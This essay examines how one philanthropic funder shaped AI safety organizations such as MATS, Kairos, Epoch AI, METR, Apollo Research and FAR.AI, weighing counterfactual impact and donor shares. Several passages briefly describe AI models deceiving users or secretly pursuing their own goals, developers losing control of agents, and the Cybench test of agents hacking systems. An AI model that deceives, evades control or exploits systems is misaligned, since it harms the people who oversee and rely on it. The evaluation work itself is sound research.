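A small version of MATS could have found other donors. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, reports that the fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, when MATS was still new. That was more than Open Philanthropy's first grant. The fund's judgment wasn't entirely separate from Open Philanthropy's, since Bergal now works on Coefficient Giving's efforts to bring people into the field. By late 2024, MATS was also thanking the investment firm DALHAP, the Foresight Institute, people who make quick grants for the SFF, and Craig Falls, who also supports CSET.

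Those donors probably couldn't have paid for today's program. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS. MATS reports that its stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. At that rate, $289,000 would support about 30 people for two months and leave nothing for housing, offices or staff. MATS could have cut or abolished the stipend, and 30 percent of the alumni it surveyed said they would have participated without one. But an unpaid program would have lost people without savings, some of whom may have been among the best participants. Without Open Philanthropy, MATS would more likely have stayed at a few dozen places than closed.

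### How many alumni would have entered the field anyway?

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 replied. Of these, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or the closely related field of AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Berger has since written that, according to MATS, more than 80 percent of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

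In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of the alumni replied, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. The 78 percent of respondents who were still doing alignment work make up about 36 percent of everyone MATS contacted. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if every nonrespondent had left the field, to 90 percent, if they had all stayed. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey data alone aren't enough to determine where.

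Even a perfect count would show only where people ended up. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't attend. She argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The programs' surveys address, at best, the first of these conditions.

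She thinks the 30 percent who would have come unpaid may be the most important finding in MATS's report, because people that committed were likely to become safety researchers anyway. The finding suggests this but does not prove it, because someone willing to work for free to enter a field may still fail to find a mentor or a job.

Organizers of a 2022 introductory course on alignment tried to estimate how many of their students would have entered the field without it. They found 123 of their 342 students working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who were already doing so when the course began. Of the other 105, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied, and 20 had not. The organizers believed that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that it had helped the 85 enter sooner or become more useful. MATS is more selective and usually takes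 people who have already done some research. On this evidence, most of its alumni would probably have entered the field anyway, though many would have arrived later or done less well.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, though he believes it has also brought in people who wouldn't have come otherwise. Speed alone can be valuable. Suppose 100 people attend, 80 enter the field, and 60 of those would have entered without the program but six months later. The program would have added 20 researchers, plus a combined 30 years of work from the other 60. If advanced AI is only a few years away, as many people in the field expect, that extra work could matter a great deal.

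The survey offers some support for this. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines a weak answer with a fairly strong one.

MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, and 123 replied. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can make the field more productive. A stronger résumé or a reference may only help one good applicant get a job over another, although it also saves employers time if it helps them find the right person.

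Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who were just accepted with people who just missed out. About 600 applicants reached the final stage in summer 2026, and roughly 480 of them didn't get an offer. But mentors rank their own applicants, so there is no single ranked list with a cutoff after the 120th person. The earlier cut to 600 would be easier to study because it relies more on scores, but studying it would measure the effect of reaching the final stage rather than of attending.

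A program's few most successful participants may also account for most of its value, and a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is a good point, but an outstanding person who starts an organization a year earlier can still be worth more than several borderline researchers.

A more basic problem is that rejected applicants can join other programs that Open Philanthropy also supports. If a study found that they do almost as well as MATS fellows, the reason might be a different Open Philanthropy grant. The study would measure how much MATS adds when those other programs exist, but without Open Philanthropy there would have been fewer of them.

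Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't published the results. Several people who replied to Thomas-Walters asked for the results to be released. The results might well answer some of these questions, and would at least show what the funder thought it was getting for its money.

### Kairos and its $50 million

Kairos, which began in mid-2024, works with people at an earlier stage. It supports university groups and runs SPAR, a program that matches beginners with research mentors. It also took over a series of workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. In 2026 it received a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It had grown from three employees that January to twelve when it announced the grant, and it aimed to have eighteen by the end of the year.

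With a tiny staff, Kairos had already expanded SPAR fivefold since taking it over and increased the number of university organizers it supported each semester from 15 to more than 100. The new money is meant to pay for a larger team, more workshops, closer support for trainees, and an incubator for new organizations that will start in early 2027. Kairos says it chose to expand partly because more funding was available, and that Coefficient Giving pushed it to be ambitious and substantially shaped its new strategy.

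The published evidence for such a large grant is modest. Kairos found about 80 past participants who had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for them, and people then checked each one. Kairos admits it is hard to know how many would have made the move anyway, but believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves, because many of the participants had taken part in no other safety program. Thomas-Walters is skeptical of raising $50 million on what Kairos itself calls a "shallow retrospective," though Coefficient Giving may have had better evidence in private.

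These results also came from a small, cheap organization, so they are weak evidence of what another $25 million a year will achieve. SPAR recently received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos says the number of strong applicants has grown too, though more slowly. Some of those people might do well with more support, but others may be training for jobs that don't exist. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that research programs will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 and finds that senior mentors and experienced managers are in shorter supply. Kairos similarly said in April 2026 that the biggest shortage was no longer of researchers. Its new programs for organizers and managers therefore have a better chance of filling jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

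### Organizations that hire the people it trained

An organization that never received a grant from Open Philanthropy can still depend on it. If it hires people whose training Open Philanthropy paid for, it may do better work or grow faster as a result. Berger has written that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and at government institutes. A government institute pays salaries out of taxes, so its accounts would show no connection with Open Philanthropy.

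This indirect dependence is weaker when the employer had other good candidates. A junior research job attracts many applicants, so the runner-up would probably do almost as well, but a senior job might stay empty for months.

This reasoning can understate the effect of removing the funder altogether. The runner-up and the next three people on the list may also have trained at programs the funder supported, and a whole generation of graduates is much harder to replace than one. Without them, employers would have had to find researchers in universities, train their own, or hire fewer people. The AI companies could have trained their own, and Anthropic now runs a fellowship program. Government institutes and small nonprofits would have had more trouble, because they can't easily outbid the companies for experienced staff.

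Founders are harder to replace than employees. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and has said that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS." His statement is unusually direct, and he had no obvious need to give a training program so much credit. Two other alumni said much the same, less firmly, about organizations they had started, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval.

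Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, made the smaller claim that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. The SFF later recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, mostly as matching funds. That grant shows that Timaeus had an independent donor, but not that MATS had helped its founders get started. Members of Timaeus then joined Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds directly. If Hoogland is right about the timing, part of the team that received the $160 million grant was ready in 2026 because of MATS, which the same funder had supported years before.

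Training can also help work that Open Philanthropy didn't set out to support. Three early MATS alumni reported working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. Two of them had joined Anthropic to help train its models, though one described the job as a mixture of alignment and training. The three were a small minority, but MATS can't control how alumni use what they learn, and AI companies are among the employers most eager to hire them.

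## Epoch AI and the public measurement of AI progress

Like MATS, Epoch AI grew out of a small project that Open Philanthropy was already supporting. Epoch estimates how much computing power AI developers use, how fast their models improve and where their chips end up. It publishes most of these estimates for free, so its readers include governments, safety researchers and the companies it measures.

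### The dataset that came first

By 2021, Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch's director, was collecting data on AI models with two colleagues. Sevilla (2021) announced the results in *Parameter counts in Machine Learning* and invited more people to join. The dataset recorded how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, each model had, and he believed it was the largest public collection of its kind.

A bigger group then estimated the training compute of 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The researchers were at several European universities, MIT and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

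Data collected by Sevilla and colleagues helped explain why earlier estimates of growth in training compute disagreed. In 2018 two OpenAI researchers had looked at 15 systems and found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Three years later Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues had data on more systems, so they could separate ordinary models from much larger corporate models, which first appeared in late 2015. Compute had doubled about every six months since 2010 for the ordinary models and about every ten months for the larger ones. A single trend line through both groups can show very fast growth when the large models arrive and a slowdown soon afterward. The distinction was tentative, because fewer than 20 systems counted as large and the researchers had first picked them out by intuition.

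Epoch's founders had a method, a dataset and some readers before they had an organization. But Open Philanthropy was already funding Sevilla when the paper came out. It also gave $42,000 through the charity AI Safety Support to expand his research group. Lennart Heim did part of his work on the paper during a summer fellowship at the Stanford initiative whose students started MATS.

Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* introduced seven founders in June 2022. They planned to hire two to four full-time staff at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000, with the think tank Rethink Priorities as their fiscal sponsor. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records that Open Philanthropy gave them $1.96 million in general support that same month. At $70,000 a year, this would have covered 28 years of one person's salary, before taxes and overheads.

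Open Philanthropy influenced Epoch's early research questions as well as its budget. Two of Epoch's first publications explained well-known models for forecasting when AI might transform society. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy developed one of the models, and her colleague Tom Davidson advised the new group. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Epoch another $188,558 for "worldview investigations," research into the big assumptions about AI behind Open Philanthropy's decisions.

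### How to estimate a number that a company keeps secret

AI companies often don't say how much computation they used to train a model. If Epoch can find out or guess what hardware a company used and for how long, it can work out the rest:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the chips' actual speed as a fraction of their top speed. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another.

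Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the training run uses 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A second method can check this estimate. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. If the model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, that is again about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two methods gave very different answers, at least one input would have to be wrong.

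Utilization is often the least certain input. In this example, a range of 30 to 50 percent gives anything from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. This uncertainty hardly matters for a long-term trend. If compute doubles every six months, assuming 40 percent when the true figure is 30 overstates a model's compute by about two and a half months of growth. The uncertainty would matter more for a law that applied only to models above a fixed amount of compute, since the estimate for a model near the threshold could fall on either side.

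Epoch also estimates the computing power, electricity use and building schedules of data centers from satellite images and construction permits. Available electricity limits how many chips a data center can run, which helps in estimating its computing power. A site with 300 megawatts could power about 200,000 chips if each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

These methods produced some of Epoch's main findings in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch has also used trade records to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion for the same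 trade. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, says this gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Epoch also uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, to measure what models can do. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Developers then move to harder tests, so an old model and a new one may have no recent test in common.

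Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks to put models on one scale. It needs at least four scores for each model. The method, which Epoch developed with Google DeepMind, is like comparing students from two schools that set different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which was harder, and everyone else's marks can be adjusted to match.

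On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch had recently changed its statistical method to estimate the uncertainty in such comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72 percent chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

FrontierMath is the best-known test that Epoch has created. It has about 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty, the hardest of which could take an expert days, and a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems. A mathematician who wrote problems for the fourth tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number at least about 20 digits long. This lets a computer mark the answers and makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

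When FrontierMath came out in late 2024, AI models solved about 2 percent of the problems. By January 2026, models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the fourth tier. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved 23 of the 48, with no limit on computation. Epoch's staff entered the problems, so the system's developers never saw them.

FrontierMath also had many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version released that June, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. A model could lose a point for a correct answer before then, so earlier scores are only approximate. Epoch found and published these errors itself, but by then people had used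 FrontierMath as a leading measure of AI's mathematical ability for about a year and a half.

In September 2026, Epoch added 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved as of that August, according to its *AI in math*. No developer can have seen the answers in advance. Another new benchmark tests whether AI can automate AI research, and Epoch's answer in October was "not yet." Epoch has also started testing some dangerous abilities, such as hacking web browsers.

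### Who uses the figures

Coefficient Giving notes that the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers, have cited Epoch. Epoch AI's (2026) report on its work in 2025 lists citations by the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and the *Financial Times*, and counts 107 notable mentions in the media and reports. Epoch's staff briefed members of Congress and the British government's AI directorate. The UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office paid Epoch for consultations.

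A citation shows that someone found a number convenient, but not that the number changed a decision. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center gives a better example. He worked on a report about AI computing strategy in Germany, and he says it relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters to compare Germany with other countries, and that it informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Epoch quoted his comment from a survey while asking for donations, but he is specific about which data he used and why.

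AI companies also use Epoch's work. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says the company uses the method behind Epoch's capabilities index to understand its unreleased models, and that this supports many of its decisions.

Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder, also uses Epoch's data. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's work on AI governance and policy, says Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for its own estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, which is central to its grantmaking. Without Epoch, then, Coefficient Giving would have had a reason to pay someone else for some of the same research.

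### How much of the money came from one funder

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The table adds up those with a stated amount, using Epoch's dates.

| Period | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to end of 2024 | $13.20 million | $0.18 million | 99% |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million | 86% |
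| January to October 2026 | $26.07 million | $0.65 million | 98% |
| Total | $47.85 million | $2.21 million | 96% |

More than half of the other donors' $2.21 million came from Jaan Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly his money. Nearly all of Epoch's listed donations therefore trace back to Tallinn or to Coefficient Giving's donors.

The total leaves out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size and everything that clients paid for research. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, which it says was 40 percent more than in 2024, so it must have raised about $7.4 million in 2024. Listed donations in those two years came to about $14.2 million, which leaves about $3.5 million from other sources, probably mostly clients. On this rough estimate, Open Philanthropy provided about 72 percent of Epoch's income in 2024 and 2025.

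Adding the same $3.5 million to the overall total lowers the funder's share from 96 percent to about 89 percent. The true share is probably a little lower, because Epoch also had paying clients in 2026. But this calculation assumes that Epoch counts each grant in the year it lists it, which may not be true of multi-year grants.

Epoch lists a grant of $4,132,488 under April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates a two-year grant of the same amount to February 2025. They are almost certainly the same grant. The choice of date would change the rows in the table but not the total or the combined estimate for 2024 and 2025.

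Coefficient Giving announced its latest grant as a renewal of $68 million over three years, but Epoch lists only $22.7 million for October 2026. That is almost exactly a third, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. Coefficient Giving described the renewal as more than double its support over the previous four years, which fits the total of about $25.1 million for earlier grants on Epoch's list. If Epoch receives the full $68 million, Coefficient Giving's share of listed donations will rise to about 98 percent unless other donors give more.

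This is also much more than Epoch has been used to spending. It had 21 full-time staff in 2025 and spent about $5 million. It now plans to roughly triple its capacity, with more data and benchmarks and new work on the economics of AI. As with Redwood, most of the money came very recently, so it can't explain how the organization started.

### Would someone else have published the same data?

Epoch could hardly have opened as a full-time organization in 2022 without Open Philanthropy. Through the end of 2024, the other listed donors gave a total of $180,000, enough to pay three people at Epoch's lowest advertised salary for one year. If Open Philanthropy had refused only the June 2022 grant, the FTX Future Fund might have funded Epoch instead. But FTX went bankrupt five months later, and Epoch would have had to look for money again.

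Epoch might also have become a consultancy. It earned perhaps $3 million or more from clients in 2024 and 2025, when it spent about $8 million. That income could have supported a smaller business, though some of it must have gone to the work clients ordered, such as paying mathematicians to write problems. Many clients had probably also heard of Epoch through the free research that Open Philanthropy funded.

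The data might have survived without Epoch. When Sevilla and colleagues published their 2022 paper, at least three other projects were collecting related information: Akronomicon, which ranked large models; Computer Progress, which tracked performance and compute; and AI Tracker, which covered what models could do. All three let Sevilla's group use some of their data. One of them might have grown into something like Epoch, although Sevilla's dataset was already three times as large as earlier ones.

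Today's best-known alternatives to Epoch partly depend on it. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, would exist without Epoch. But it has paid Epoch for research on the cost of AI development, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford says his colleagues use Epoch's work extensively. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global trends, also gets some of its AI data from Epoch, including the data for *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Without Epoch, both would have had to find other sources or leave some charts out.

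Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, could have replaced more of Epoch's work on benchmarks. AI developers also publish their own scores, though they have a reason to choose flattering ones. Without Epoch, the public would still have had plenty of information about which models were best, but probably fewer independent checks and less historical data on a single scale.

Coefficient Giving argues that there is often little commercial incentive to produce reliable public data on AI. This argument is stronger for publishing the data than for collecting it. Data on chips and data centers has commercial value, and Epoch's clients have included the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Analysts would have gathered some of this information for investors anyway, but they would have had little reason to give it away, since their clients pay for information that others don't have.

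In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla claims that no other organization fills quite the same role. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the history partly supports him. OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute was influential, yet its researchers had published only one addendum by the time Sevilla's group began. Without Epoch, people would probably have kept making occasional estimates, and a volunteer project or university group might have maintained a smaller database. Free, frequently updated tracking of data centers is the work least likely to exist without Epoch. Open Philanthropy's general support helped make the tracker possible, since Epoch launched it in 2025, before Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million specifically for the project in March 2026.

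### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

General support let Epoch take on projects that Open Philanthropy had not chosen. Of these, the FrontierMath benchmark caused the most trouble. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and made an agreement with OpenAI, one of the companies whose models would be tested.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. It named OpenAI the following month, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, but still didn't say who owned the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then confirmed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had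 access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing.

Critics had two main complaints. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known they were working for an AI company, and some might have refused if they had. OpenAI could also, in principle, train its models on the answers, which would make its scores meaningless. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had promised not to do this, but only verbally. One reader told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse.

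The first complaint was fair, and Epoch accepted it. It admitted that it had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, even though the contract would have allowed it to tell all of them that an AI company was paying.

The suspicion that OpenAI cheated has less support. When Epoch tested the released version of o3, the model scored lower than OpenAI had reported, and Epoch published the result even though it embarrassed a client. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that the difference may be because OpenAI used a more powerful setup or more computing time, or because the two tests used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested earlier. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

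OpenAI later also commissioned FrontierMath's fourth tier, with 20 of its 50 problems held back. Epoch has promised to own its future benchmarks, give all AI companies equal access to them and disclose who is funding them from the start. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

FrontierMath depended more on OpenAI's money than on Open Philanthropy's. OpenAI probably would have wanted a hard private test anyway, and could have hired mathematicians without Epoch. If it had, outsiders might never have seen independent scores for OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI instead hired Epoch, which Open Philanthropy's grants had helped build, and Epoch's involvement made the results public.

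### Mechanize and the case against neutrality

Some people worried from the beginning that Epoch's data could speed up AI development. After Epoch posted *Announcing Epoch* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that *The Economist* had used its work in an article called "The blessings of scale," and feared that such coverage would encourage companies to build bigger models. Sevilla replied that companies already had huge incentives to do so, and that people working on safety needed good information. He also recalled at least three cases in which Epoch had dropped a project or removed details to avoid drawing attention to something.

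These worries grew in April 2025, when Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces and training data to teach AI systems to do people's jobs. Its stated aim was "full automation of all work," and many people responded with anger or ridicule (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

Critics who cared about AI safety objected that donations meant to reduce the risks of AI had paid the salaries of people who were now trying to speed up the development of powerful AI. Some compared the company to Anthropic, whose founders also had ties to effective altruism, and feared that the movement was again supplying talent and credibility to the industry it worried about.

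Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, not Mechanize, so the link is indirect. Before joining Epoch, Besiroglu had done research at MIT and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked for the forecasting company Metaculus. He could have started a company without joining Epoch. AI developers also have strong commercial reasons to pay for training material, so other suppliers would have served much of the same market. But several of the founders had worked together at Epoch, where they studied what holds AI progress back, so Mechanize might well not exist in its current form without Epoch. Its effect on AI progress may still be much smaller than its ambitions suggest.

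Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, left to start the safety group Apollo Research, which he also credits to MATS. Epoch knowingly hires people with very different beliefs about AI and expects some of them to leave and act on those beliefs, though it says it is not trying to incubate companies.

This is part of a broader policy of neutrality. Epoch AI takes no position on whether AI progress is good, doesn't lobby and doesn't make policy recommendations. It may accept work that speeds up or slows down AI, provided the main purpose is to improve public understanding. Before taking on a client, it asks whether the results will be public and whether it will keep full control over what it publishes. It makes some exceptions, such as confidential advice to governments.

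The policy has a practical advantage. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says that policymakers in Washington see Epoch as trusted "by all camps." An organization that campaigned against AI companies would find it harder to persuade the companies' supporters that the same data were right, and it would probably lose some of the companies' cooperation.

Several ties could make outsiders doubt Epoch's independence. It depends on one funder for most of its income, and two of the four board members it named in January 2026, Cotra and Davidson, had worked for that funder. It also sells research to AI companies and invests some of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch argues that these investments would give it more money if AI takes off, when its work would matter most, but they also give it a financial interest in the success of an industry it measures.

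These ties give Epoch conflicting incentives, since Coefficient Giving worries about advanced AI while Epoch's clients and investments benefit from it. Epoch discloses the ties and publishes much of its data, so other researchers can check many of its estimates. This protects against bias better than a promise of neutrality, but it works less well for private benchmarks such as FrontierMath, where outsiders had little chance to find errors.

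Neither controversy seems to have deterred the funder. It gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, although it may have decided to do so before the launch. It knew about both controversies when it approved the $68 million renewal the following year. It apparently judged that reliable public data was worth the risk that some of Epoch's staff and readers would use what they learned to speed up AI.

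## Evaluation organizations and the tests they use

Evaluation organizations test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, such as breaking into computer systems or deceiving users, whereas Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They sometimes test a model before its developer releases it. Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of three of the best-known independent groups: METR (through a parent organization), Apollo Research and FAR.AI. But AI companies, governments and other donors now run or pay for similar tests, so it is harder to tell what would be missing without Open Philanthropy.

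### METR's donors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded to do theoretical work on alignment. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took its present name that December.

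| Date | Known funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy, to ARC |
| November 2022 | $1.25 million over two years | Open Philanthropy, to ARC |
| October 2024 | about $17 million | The Audacious Project |
| 2025 | up to $548,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) |
| February to August 2026 | about $71 million in commitments | various donors |

Open Philanthropy lists both of its grants to ARC as general support, so ARC could spend them on theoretical research, evaluations or both. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes the second grant, whose planned term ended about a year after METR became independent. The grant records don't show how much of either grant went to the evaluations team.

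METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test advanced AI systems. METR got about $17 million of this to study whether models can act on their own. RAND, which concentrates on deliberate misuse, got the rest. The SFF gave METR much less. Longterm Wiki records $120,000 outright and $428,000 in matching funds.

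Fundraising then became much easier. In its *Progress Report* (2025), published that November, METR said each of its three main programs could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million combined. By the following August, it had raised nearly five times that total in six months, though some of the commitments may cover several years.

METR names more than a dozen current supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The list ends with "many others," but METR would be unlikely to leave out one of its main donors. Coefficient Giving may still have helped indirectly, since it advises more than 20 donors on AI safety. Open Philanthropy also helped Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's supporters, with its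 early costs.

METR therefore doesn't seem to owe its present size to Open Philanthropy's grants. ARC's evaluations team would probably have started without them too, perhaps with fewer people, though this is less certain. ARC would have needed only about $1.5 million to replace both grants, and Christiano was well known enough that other donors might have provided it. METR has since benefited from careers that Open Philanthropy paid for, and its technical staff now includes Ajeya Cotra from Open Philanthropy and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood.

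### Why METR needs donations at all

METR has chosen never to accept funding from AI companies, including those whose models it tests, although several give it free use of their models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that it would consider donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

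The stricter rule excludes some of the people most likely to give, including Anthropic employees who could become rich from their shares. METR's costs are also high. Barnes says it has to compete with AI companies for researchers, because judging a company's safety arguments requires people who understand how it trains its models. A group with these rules and salaries can hardly exist without philanthropy or public money. METR's history shows that, at least by 2024, such a group could find philanthropic funding outside Open Philanthropy.

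### Apollo Research and FAR.AI

The case that Apollo Research exists because of Open Philanthropy is stronger. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive people or secretly pursue their own goals. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, when Apollo was new, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records another $2,178,700 in May 2024.

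Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, came from Epoch and MATS, both of which Open Philanthropy was also funding. If Open Philanthropy had refused only Apollo's startup grant, Hobbhahn could have asked the SFF and other funders for money, and might have opened a smaller Apollo. If Open Philanthropy had never worked on AI safety, Apollo would probably not exist, because Hobbhahn would likely have lacked the training and colleagues that led him to start it. Someone else might still have studied deception in AI models, since researchers at AI companies were also interested in it.

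FAR.AI, which opened in 2022, studies weaknesses in AI systems and runs workshops for researchers. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 for general support in December 2022. FAR.AI also received $2.4 million for research expenses in 2024. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that donors had made during 2025. The group planned to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30, start a team on technical questions in AI policy, and train at least 20 fellows a year.

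FAR.AI names five main donors: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It doesn't say how much each gave. FAR.AI says having a variety of donors protects its independence and guards against changes in funding.

Open Philanthropy is the most likely source of the money for FAR.AI's grant from CSET. Most of CSET's donations had come from Open Philanthropy, and CSET may still have been spending that money in 2025. CSET's newer donors could have paid for the grant instead, and no public record shows which donor's money was used. If it was Open Philanthropy's, two of the five names on the list trace back to Moskovitz and Tuna.

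The AI Safety Fund also overlaps with the others. Its money comes partly from AI companies, but Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn were among its first donors in 2023. The money from FAR.AI's five supporters therefore comes mainly from four sources: Moskovitz and Tuna, Schmidt, Tallinn, and the AI industry. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, FAR.AI could lose CSET's contribution too, but it would still have more alternative funders than Epoch has.

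### Cybench: a test of hacking

A donor can also pay for a test without supporting the organization that uses it. Anyone can run a published test, including companies and governments that have never dealt with the donor.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built at Stanford University from 40 tasks in four professional hacking competitions. In these "capture the flag" competitions, contestants find a weakness in a computer system and use it to obtain a secret string of text, the flag. In one task, a file reveals the administrator's username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker skip the one-time passcode. The contestant has to notice both and combine them.

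An AI agent attempts the same tasks by typing commands into a Linux computer. It reads the output of each command, chooses the next one, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of attempts. A program checks whether the agent found the flag. The researchers also split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the error, so a model can get partial credit.

The researchers measured each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it in competition, which ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. In 2024 they tested eight models. Without the smaller questions as a guide, none solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

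Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the $2.94 million grant for this work to July 2024. The paper appeared a month later, so the team must have done much of the work before the award. The team may have started in the hope of getting the money, since Open Philanthropy was running an open call for tests of AI agents and had approved another grant under it in March. If the team would have finished the first version anyway, the grant mainly paid for later work.

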